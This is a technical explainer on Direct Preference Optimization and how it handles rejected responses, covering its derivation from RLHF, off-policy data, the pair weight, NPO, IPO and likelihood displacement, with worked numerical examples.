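# Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Negative Examples: Rejected Responses, Off-Policy Data and Reasoning

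## What is DPO, and where do its negative examples come from?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers then used to fit models to human preferences. Developers adopted DPO within months. In the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant, and attributes its influence mostly to convenience, because it needs less computing power than RLHF and is easier to write from scratch.

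In each pair, the better response is called the chosen response and the worse one is called the rejected response. The rejected response is DPO's negative example, and DPO always trains the model by comparing it with the chosen response.

### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word such as "learn" or "-ing". At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the prompt and on the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

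$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. The policy $\pi$, a term from reinforcement learning, here means the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion. Training code therefore works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

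### Why imitation cannot use a bad response

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given responses. Training reduces a loss, $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ averaged over the examples, which falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the example. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows that minimising this loss amounts to bringing the model's distribution as close as possible to that of the expert who wrote the examples.

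This scheme can't make use of a bad response, because the model learns to write whatever is in the training set. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trace the problem to the loss function, which rewards the token in the example but doesn't specifically penalize any other. Because the probabilities at each position add up to one, raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the rest, but the loss function doesn't target the tokens of a bad response.

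Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small model, on only the chosen responses from a dialogue dataset. Both the chosen and rejected responses became more likely, and some rejected responses ended up with a higher log probability than the chosen ones. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained a far larger model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, on correct solutions to mathematics problems. The incorrect solutions also became more likely and remained only a little less likely than the correct ones. A likely reason is that two answers to the same question share much of their wording and layout, so training on one partly trains the model to produce the other.

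Many training recipes work within this limit by sampling answers, discarding the bad ones and imitating the rest. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such training is stable, but object that it wastes the computation spent on the discarded answers. The waste is greatest on hard problems, where correct answers are scarce.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

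RLHF uses bad responses. An SFT model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person marks the one they prefer. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The rejected answer reads, in part, "Just say you were busy and didn't have time."

To get from such choices to numbers, RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

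$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% when they differ by 1 and 95% when they differ by 3. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the chance, and the whole derivation of DPO depends on this property.

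The developer then trains a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It is often a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer on top. Training adjusts it until the Bradley–Terry formula assigns a high probability to the choices people made.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its responses score well. The objective is

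$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model, usually taken at the start of training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and beta ($\beta$) sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing odd text on which the reward model is unreliable, or repeat a few high-scoring answers. The drawback of RLHF is that it requires keeping several models in memory and generating text from the policy throughout training.

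### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They start from the objective above and ask which policy would maximise it for a given reward. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

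Now define a new distribution, which takes the reference model and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the expression to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are equal. So the best policy is $\pi^*$.

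Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives each a 50% probability. A has reward 1 and B has reward 0. With beta at 1, the best policy gives A 73% and B 27%. With beta at 0.5, the penalty is weaker, and A gets 88%.

The formula is exact, but nobody can use it directly. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{51}$ responses of just ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turn the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

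$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward is now written as the sum of two terms. The first measures how much the best policy has raised or lowered the response's probability relative to the reference model. The second, $\beta\log Z(x)$, depends only on the prompt and is still impractical to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the second term cancels.

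The two-answer example shows the cancellation. With beta at 1, the log ratio is $\log(0.73/0.5)$, about 0.38, for A and about −0.62 for B. Each is below the true reward by $\log Z$, about 0.62, so $\log Z$ cancels when we subtract one log ratio from the other, leaving the true reward difference of exactly 1.

It remains to replace the unknown best policy with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and to adjust it until the observed preferences become as probable as possible. The part of the reward that does not cancel is then the implicit reward of a response, which is beta times its log probability ratio:

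$$\hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c)-\hat r(y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. The difference in the bracket is the margin. At the start, policy and reference are the same, the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose that beta is 0.1, and that after some training the log probability of the chosen response has risen by 2 while that of the rejected one has fallen by 6. The margin is then 0.8 and the loss 0.37. Each step of training pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, with a force that weakens as the margin grows.

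This takes a few lines of code. The program needs four log probabilities per pair, one for each response under each model, and it can compute the two from the reference model in advance. The model generates no text during training.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the change of variables loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same best policy, and DPO can represent one member of every such family. DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can represent any distribution. The equivalence applies to the end point of training, not to how the probability of each response changes along the way. Since the loss contains only a difference between terms for the two responses, it fixes neither probability separately.

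### Where the pairs come from

In the original method, the reference model writes both responses and people label them. Rafailov and colleagues mostly reused existing datasets instead. For summarising Reddit posts, they used human preferences over summaries from a different but similarly trained model. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 170,000 conversations that each end in two responses from an unidentified large model. They had no access to that model, so they fine-tuned another one on the chosen responses to get a reference model that better matched the data. According to Lambert, most of today's popular preference datasets use a strong model instead of people to rate other models' responses and pick the winner.

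Mathematics allows an easier method, because a program can check a final answer. Researchers in this area often test models on three sets of problems. GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems. MATH is generally harder and draws on high-school competitions, covering topics such as algebra, geometry and probability. The third is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a Mathematical Association of America competition. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses the 2025 edition, which has two exams of 15 problems each.

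Leading models have largely solved GSM8K and MATH, and they are close to solving AIME. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) reports near-perfect scores for frontier models on AIME problems, and Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Benchmarks* how they replaced the competition problems on their evaluation platform, MathArena, with questions from research papers. The older benchmarks are still useful for comparing ways of training a weaker model. For instance, Llama-2-70B-Chat started at 55.6% on GSM8K in the experiments of Pang and colleagues, which leaves plenty of room for one method to beat another.

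In those experiments, the model wrote 30 solutions for each GSM8K training problem. A program sorted them into correct and incorrect by comparing their final answers with the one in the dataset. It then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones in order, returning to the start of a list when it ran out, until it had 10 pairs per problem. If the model had found no correct solution, the human-written one from the dataset served as the correct one. Problems with no incorrect solutions were left out. Each round produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. *MDPO* (2025) uses much the same method but keeps only problems for which the model produced both correct and incorrect solutions. Le Roux and colleagues, working with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, sampled 16 solutions per GSM8K problem and formed up to 16 pairs.

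In all these cases, the label is based on whether the final answer is correct, so a rejected solution may have nine correct steps and one mistake, and a chosen solution may have reached the right answer by luck.

### Two kinds of off-policy data

Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) count expert demonstrations, ready-made preference pairs, a teacher model's outputs and saved samples from earlier versions of the same model as off-policy. They treat offline versus online training as a separate distinction, which usually depends on whether the dataset stays fixed or new data keeps arriving. Standard DPO is both offline and off-policy.

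The term "off-policy" thus covers two different situations. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), another survey, also separates methods that use external demonstrations from methods that handle stale data.

A model may train on its own earlier samples, as with the pairs used by Pang and colleagues and by Le Roux and colleagues, who compared DPO with methods that weight each response by its own reward. At the first step the data is on-policy, because the policy, the reference model and the model that generated the data are identical, and every response has a probability ratio of 1. Each update then moves the policy a little further from the model that generated the data, until it is learning from answers it might no longer give. Sampling new responses from the current policy removes this gap, and Pang and colleagues did so at the start of every round.

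When another model wrote the responses, the mismatch between the data and the policy exists before training begins. The policy may assign both responses very low probability, and may never have been likely to make the mistake in the rejected one. The DPO loss doesn't reflect this because it measures change relative to the reference model. The policy starts as a copy of that model, so the margin starts at 0 regardless of which model wrote the pair. Findings about models that drift away from their own samples may not apply here, and vice versa.

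Developers disagree on how much it matters which model wrote the responses. *ChatGLM-Math* (2024) reports that it was "critically important" to sample both answers from the model being trained. Work around Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, led to a similar view, that at least some responses should come from the model being trained. But two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. The reasoning, as Lambert explains, is that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than which model wrote them.

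Some pairs combine responses from different models. *InfiAlign* (2025) takes its chosen solutions from strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and its rejected ones from the trained model's own errors. These pairs are off-policy in both senses. Because the correct solutions come from stronger models and the incorrect ones from the trained model, the trained model could widen the margin partly by picking up the stronger models' style.

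## How hard does DPO push a rejected response down?

Training can reduce the DPO loss by making the chosen response more likely, the rejected one less likely, or both. The gradient of the loss shows how hard each training step pushes on the two responses. It points in the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the loss fastest, and each training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

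Let $m$ be the margin. The slope of the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The margin depends on the parameters only through the policy's two log probabilities, because the reference model stays fixed. For one pair, the chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\Big]$$

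A step against this gradient raises the log probability of the chosen response (the first term in the bracket) and lowers that of the rejected response (the second). The factor $\sigma(-m)$, called the pair weight, scales both terms equally. The beta in front is the same for every pair.

Rafailov and colleagues describe the pair weight as a measure of how wrongly the implicit reward ranks the two responses. It is also the probability that a person would prefer the rejected response, calculated by putting the current implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula. The weight is above 1/2 when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round, and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

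### The pair weight

The weight is easier to read in terms of probability ratios. Let $r_w$ be the probability ratio of the chosen (winning) response and $r_l$ that of the rejected (losing) one. An implicit reward is beta times the logarithm of such a ratio, so

$$\sigma(-m)=\frac{r_l^{\beta}}{r_l^{\beta}+r_w^{\beta}}$$

At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the weight is 1/2. The weight shrinks as the rejected response's ratio falls relative to the chosen response's ratio.

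The reference model appears in the gradient only inside this fraction, so apart from the starting point, the pair weight is the only thing in DPO that ties the policy to the reference model. Because the two responses share one weight, DPO can't push the rejected response down less without also pushing the chosen one up less.

Suppose that beta is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and that both responses are 300 tokens long. After some training, the chosen response is half as likely as it was, and the rejected response is less likely by a factor of $10^{20}$. That sounds extreme, but over 300 tokens it is an average fall of about 14% per token, for example from a probability of 0.9 to 0.77. Then

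$$r_w^{0.1}=0.5^{0.1}\approx0.933,\qquad r_l^{0.1}=(10^{-20})^{0.1}=0.01$$

and the pair weight is $0.01/0.943$, or about 0.011, down from 0.5. The loss has dropped from 0.693 to about 0.011. As far as the loss is concerned, the model has almost finished learning this pair, although the good answer has become less likely. The fate of the chosen response hardly matters at this stage. If its probability had doubled instead of halving, the pair weight would be 0.009.

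How far the rejected response falls before the push fades depends heavily on beta. The table shows the factor by which the rejected response's probability must drop for the pair weight to fall to 0.1 and 0.01, if the chosen response keeps its original probability. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts and the table's other four values in a test on film reviews.

| Beta | Fall needed for a pair weight of 0.1 | Fall needed for a pair weight of 0.01 |
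|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about $10^{19}$ | about $10^{40}$ |
| 0.1 | 3.5 billion | about $10^{20}$ |
| 0.5 | 81 | 9,801 |
| 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

These factors apply to the whole response, so the average fall per token depends on its length. A ten-token response would need an average fall of 99% per token to reach a factor of $10^{20}$. The 14% in the example is also only an average. The loss would be the same if one token accounted for the entire drop and the probabilities of the other 299 stayed the same.

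### What the pair weight leaves out

The pair weight scales the two gradients, but the size of the update also depends on the gradients themselves. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) warns that as an incorrect answer becomes less likely, the gradient of its log probability can grow, so each push makes the next one larger. The paper also reports that on the MATH problems, gradients were consistently larger for rejected solutions than for chosen ones.

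This growth has a ceiling for each token. A language model computes token probabilities from raw scores called logits. The slope of a token's log probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The slope is 0.1 when $p = 0.9$ and 0.99 when $p = 0.01$. A token that starts at $p = 0.9$ therefore gets easier to push down at first, by up to about ten times, but then the slope levels off while the pair weight keeps shrinking.

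Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict this in *3D-Properties*. They calculate that, with beta below 1, DPO's gradient on the rejected response grows without limit as the response's probability approaches zero. But they take the gradient with respect to the probability, while the pair weight multiplies a gradient of the log probability. Multiplying their gradient by the rejected response's probability converts it to a gradient with respect to the log probability, which shrinks towards zero. A training step changes the logits, which changes a tiny probability in proportion to its size.

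Their analysis does indicate that the rejected response tends to move much faster than the chosen one. Part of the reason is that a log probability can't rise above 0 but can fall indefinitely, so pushing the rejected response down can increase the margin without limit. By contrast, if a chosen response of 300 tokens starts with an average token probability of 0.9, even making it certain would add only about 3.2 to the margin at a beta of 0.1.

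The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects how hard DPO pushes. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. AdamW, a common alternative, does much the same. If the weights of all pairs shrink together, these optimisers partly undo the shrinkage. The weights therefore control each pair's share of a step, which is smaller for pairs with a wider margin, more reliably than they control the size of the step.

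### Pushing down without a brake

A more direct way to use a bad response is to minimise its log probability. This loss has no lower bound, since a log probability can always fall further, and the downward push does not weaken as the response becomes less likely.

Rafailov and colleagues tested a version of this under the name "unlikelihood". It raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the second term can be scaled by a coefficient between 0 and 1. When that coefficient is 1, the gradient is the bracketed term of the DPO gradient multiplied by a constant, so the first training step points in the same direction as DPO's. Without DPO's pair weight, the gradient no longer depends on the reference model.

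The method produced mostly meaningless text on harder tasks. The appendix of Rafailov and colleagues' paper prints two attempts at summarising Reddit posts. One starts with "girl" and then consists almost entirely of the word "when". The other mentions an old woman tripping, then breaks down in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to lowering probabilities without constraint, and they left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons. Two samples are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they are consistent with the mathematics. Lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others, and nothing in the loss requires those others to be sensible.

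The name is somewhat unfair to the original method. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. With a decoder that always picked the likeliest next token, 43% of the short word sequences in their model's output were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Their loss penalises an unwanted token $c$ by

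$$-\log\big(1-p(c)\big)$$

and adds this to ordinary training on the correct token. The slope of this penalty with respect to the token's logit is $p(c)$, so the push weakens as the token becomes unlikely. At a probability of 0.01 the slope is 0.01. Minimising $\log p(c)$ directly gives a slope of 0.99 at the same point. Welleck and colleagues found that their method made text less repetitive, while the baseline that borrowed its name produced little except repetition.

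### Negative Preference Optimization

DPO may avoid this collapse because its weight fades or because it always has a good response to raise. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, provide a way to separate the two explanations. They studied unlearning, which means making a model forget part of its training data, such as private information. The standard approach was gradient ascent, which lowers the log probability of the unwanted text with a constant weight. They found that it soon destroyed the model's general abilities and turned its answers into gibberish.

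Their replacement, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), takes the DPO loss and deletes the chosen response. With $r$ as the probability ratio of the unwanted text, the loss and the weight on its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+r^{\beta}\big),\qquad \text{weight}=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{r^{\beta}+1}$$

The NPO weight is twice the weight DPO would give the pair if the chosen response stayed at its original probability. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the model forgets the text. In the limit as beta approaches zero, the weight no longer falls, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

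Zhang and colleagues prove how much difference this makes in a simple case, a logistic regression classifier whose examples overlap little. The distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. This is because NPO's weight shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With beta at 0.1, once the text is unlikely, each further tenfold fall in its probability weakens the push by about a fifth, so the model keeps moving but more and more slowly. The same applies to the rejected half of DPO.

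They then tested NPO on a benchmark called TOFU, using Llama-2-7B-chat. The model is first trained on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, and then has to forget some of those authors. A statistical test compares the result with a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors. Zhang and colleagues count a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, because the test then finds no clear difference between the two models. When 1% of the authors had to be forgotten, gradient ascent scored best at the sixth step and then declined drastically. At 5%, only the NPO methods passed the threshold. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the data to be kept passed while preserving most of the model's abilities.

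The best results thus still relied on good text. Adding some training on the retained data improved both forgetting and general abilities, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The clearest evidence about the weight comes from their smaller experiment on a synthetic classification task. Gradient ascent collapsed even with training on the retained data, while NPO and DPO stayed stable with the same addition. The fading weight therefore prevented a collapse that good examples alone did not. Le Roux and colleagues' reward-weighted method also pushes a wrong answer down less as it becomes unlikely, but it uses that answer's own probability ratio instead of a comparison with a chosen response.

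### When one response always wins

The pair weight slows the fall of a rejected response but never reaches zero. Whether the fall stops depends on the preferences. If people choose response A over B 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies a reward difference of about 1, which is also the margin that minimises DPO's loss over many such judgements. The judgements that favour B keep the margin from growing past that point.

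Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider the case where response A is always preferred to response B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that A is preferred approaches 1 only as the difference between their rewards goes to infinity. With an infinite difference, the best policy gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta.

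Suppose two answers, A and B, each have a 50% probability under the reference model, and beta is 10, a very strong penalty for leaving that model. The best policy gives A a probability of 61% if A wins 99% of the time, 80% if it wins 999,999 times in a million, and 100% if it always wins. Beta limits how far the policy moves from the reference model at any win rate below 100%. At exactly 100%, beta doesn't change the end point, but it still affects how fast training gets there, as the table above shows.

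Small samples create the same problem artificially. Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that people would prefer 80% of the time. With three independent judgements, there is a 51% chance that all three favour it. With one judgement per pair, the recorded preference is always unanimous, so a response that appears once in the data and loses has no recorded win to offset the loss.

To illustrate this, they trained tiny policies that choose among three actions, with no language involved. The data held one comparison for each pair of actions. The first action beat both others, and the second beat the third. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the first action at every setting of the penalty they tried.

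Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF is less exposed to this problem because it trains a separate reward model. That model never outputs infinite rewards, and developers usually restrain it further during training, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Training a real language model with DPO differs from this example in two ways. One set of parameters serves all prompts, so conflicting judgements about similar responses can limit each other's effect even if each pair appears only once. Developers also stop training early, usually after about one pass through the data, as Yan and colleagues note. An actual run moves toward the infinite margin but stops well short of it.

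### Correct against incorrect answers

Pairs of correct and incorrect solutions are exactly the case where one response always wins, because a program that compares final answers picks the correct solution every time. The margin between the two responses therefore has no finite optimum. It can have one when preferences conflict, as people's preferences about the tone of an email may.

Suppose instead that reinforcement learning gives a correct solution a reward of 1 and an incorrect one a reward of 0. The best policy under the RLHF objective then raises the odds of the correct solution against the incorrect one by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when beta is 1 and about 22,000 when beta is 0.1. The factor is finite because the difference in reward is finite. DPO receives only the order of the two solutions, so if one is always preferred, it pushes the odds toward infinity. *Reinforcement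 Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, names the restriction to preference data as DPO's main downside, since policy-gradient methods can use any reward, including one from an automatic check.

The DPO loss acts on the whole rejected response, not just the mistake in it. As Oh and colleagues point out, pushing a wrong solution down can also suppress steps that correct solutions need. This is a reason not to push a wrong answer's probability all the way to zero.

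### A finite target

Azar and colleagues attribute the problem to the scale on which DPO measures preferences. The Bradley–Terry reward difference is the logarithm of the odds that one response beats the other. On that scale, raising the win rate from 95% to 98% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%, and raising it from 98% to 100% is an infinite increase. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), uses the win rate itself, which can't exceed 100%.

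For two equally common responses of which one always wins, the winner's average winning rate is 3/4 and the loser's is 1/4. Each response meets the other half the time, and meets a copy of itself, which counts as a draw, the other half. The difference is 1/2, and dividing it by beta gives the target for the gap between the two log probability ratios. The loss for a pair is proportional to

$$\left(\log\frac{r_w}{r_l}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

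With beta at 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5, so the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one should rise by a factor of about 148. The gap in the worked example above was 45.4. DPO would still widen that gap weakly, while IPO would narrow it by raising the probability of the rejected response and lowering that of the chosen one. In the two-answer example with beta at 10, IPO's best policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 51%, so a strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model even when the preference is unanimous.

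*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024), a paper on machine translation, adopts IPO's target because a translation that a person has corrected always counts as better than the original. On mathematical problems, however, Yan and colleagues found that IPO did worse with their Baichuan2 models than their own variant of DPO, which gives the rejected response a separate beta. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small examples with a handful of actions, and left language models to future work. Their argument shows that DPO has no stopping point when one response is always preferred, but not that a gap of $1/(2\beta)$ is the best place to stop.

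*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) keeps the Bradley–Terry model but limits the margin directly. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions, and clips the difference between the two implicit rewards at twice the largest possible reward. Once a pair passes that bound, its loss stops changing and no longer pushes the rejected response down.

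Like DPO, IPO constrains only the difference between the two responses. A pair can reach the target of 5 even if the chosen response falls to half its original probability, provided the rejected one falls to about 1/300 of its own.

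## Why does the chosen response often become less likely too?

The DPO loss can fall while the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, and this often happens. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log probability of the chosen responses falls along with the preference loss. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be just as good or much worse.

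*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report this effect and describes it as DPO's tendency to reduce the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses to zero. Researchers agree less about the cause.

### Separate logits rule it out

Suppose every possible response had its own logit, which training could change without affecting any other. The log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses contain the same normalising term, which cancels when DPO takes their difference. The gradient of that difference is +1 for the chosen logit, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for all the rest, so a DPO step raises the first, lowers the second and leaves the others unchanged.

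Under these conditions the chosen response must become more likely, because no other logit rises. If three responses start at 0.60 (chosen), 0.30 (rejected) and 0.10, and a step raises the chosen logit by 1 and lowers the rejected logit by 1, the new probabilities are 0.89, 0.06 and 0.05. More steps on the same pair move the probabilities further in the same direction.

Displacement must therefore come from shared parameters. A real model computes the probabilities of all responses from the same parameters, so a change that makes the rejected response less likely also changes the probabilities of others, including the chosen one.

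### An example with three tokens

A language model turns the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. It also has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of the hidden vector and that token's output vector, which is calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results.

In this example, the vocabulary has three tokens and each response is one token long. The output vectors are (1, 0) for the chosen token, (1.2, −1) for the rejected one and (0, 1) for the third. The starting probabilities are again 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Training changes only the hidden vector.

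DPO widens the gap between the chosen and rejected logits by moving the hidden vector along the difference between the two tokens' output vectors, which is (1, 0) − (1.2, −1) = (−0.2, 1). The two vectors have similar first coordinates, so the subtraction nearly cancels them. The result points almost exactly towards the third token, which is not in the training pair.

| Total move along (−0.2, 1) | Chosen | Rejected | Third |
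|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.95 |

The chosen token's probability rises a little at first, while the rejected token still has probability to lose. After that, the third token's probability grows and both of the others shrink. The gap between the chosen and rejected log probabilities grows at every step, by 2.08 in total after a move of 2, so the loss keeps falling. With beta at 0.1, the margin is still only 0.21 at that point, so the pair weight has dropped only from 0.50 to 0.45 and DPO's updates are almost as strong as before.

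If training also changes the output vectors, this adds a harmless effect, as if the tokens had separate logits. Razin and colleagues prove that when the hidden vector stays fixed and each response is one token long, the chosen token never loses probability. In this small example, the harmless effect would outweigh the effect of changing the hidden vector if both kinds of parameter moved at the same rate. In a real model, the hidden vector depends on all the layers before it, so it can move much more in one step, and we need experiments to tell which effect is stronger.

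### Gradient entanglement

A general condition for the fall comes from Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. After one small DPO step on a pair, the two log probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c)\approx C\big(\|g_c\|^2-\langle g_c,g_r\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_r)\approx C\big(\langle g_c,g_r\rangle-\|g_r\|^2\big)$$

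$C$ is the learning rate times beta times the pair weight. It sets how far the two responses move in a step but not in which direction.

The inner product $\langle g_c,g_r\rangle$ appears in both formulas, so the change in each response's likelihood depends partly on the other's gradient. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. When the inner product is small or negative, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. Both become less likely if it exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$, and both become more likely if it exceeds $\|g_r\|^2$, which is worse when the aim is to stop a model from giving unsafe answers. The margin grows or stays the same in every case.

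Equivalently, the chosen response becomes less likely when the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is larger than the length of $g_c$ divided by the length of $g_r$. If the lengths are 3 and 5, the threshold is 0.6. At a cosine of 0.5, the chosen log probability rises by $1.5C$. At 0.8, it falls by $3C$ while the rejected one falls by $13C$.

Long gradients for rejected responses therefore make displacement more likely. Both Yuan et al. and Oh et al. report that the rejected response's gradient is often longer than the chosen response's. When Yuan et al. trained Mistral 7B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall together.

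The three-token example follows the same rule. At the start, the inner product of the two gradients is −0.15, and the chosen token's probability rises. After a move of 1, the inner product is 0.41, which exceeds the chosen gradient's squared length of 0.14, so the chosen token's probability falls. By then the third token has a third of the probability, so raising either of the other two takes probability mostly from it, and the two gradients point in similar directions.

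### Shared words

When responses are longer, identical words can also make the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses similar. Yuan and colleagues study pairs that differ in a single token in the middle. DPO pushes the probability of the words after that token up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. Since the words are the same and their contexts are nearly the same, the two pushes act on nearly the same parameters.

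The same change in a logit changes the log probability of an unlikely token more than that of a likely one. So if the shared words are somewhat less likely after the rejected token than after the chosen one, the downward push is stronger than the upward push, and the shared words lose probability in both responses. Yuan and colleagues prove this for a simplified model that assumes this ordering. The differing token's probability still changes as intended, but the drop across a long enough shared ending can outweigh that change and make the chosen response less likely overall.

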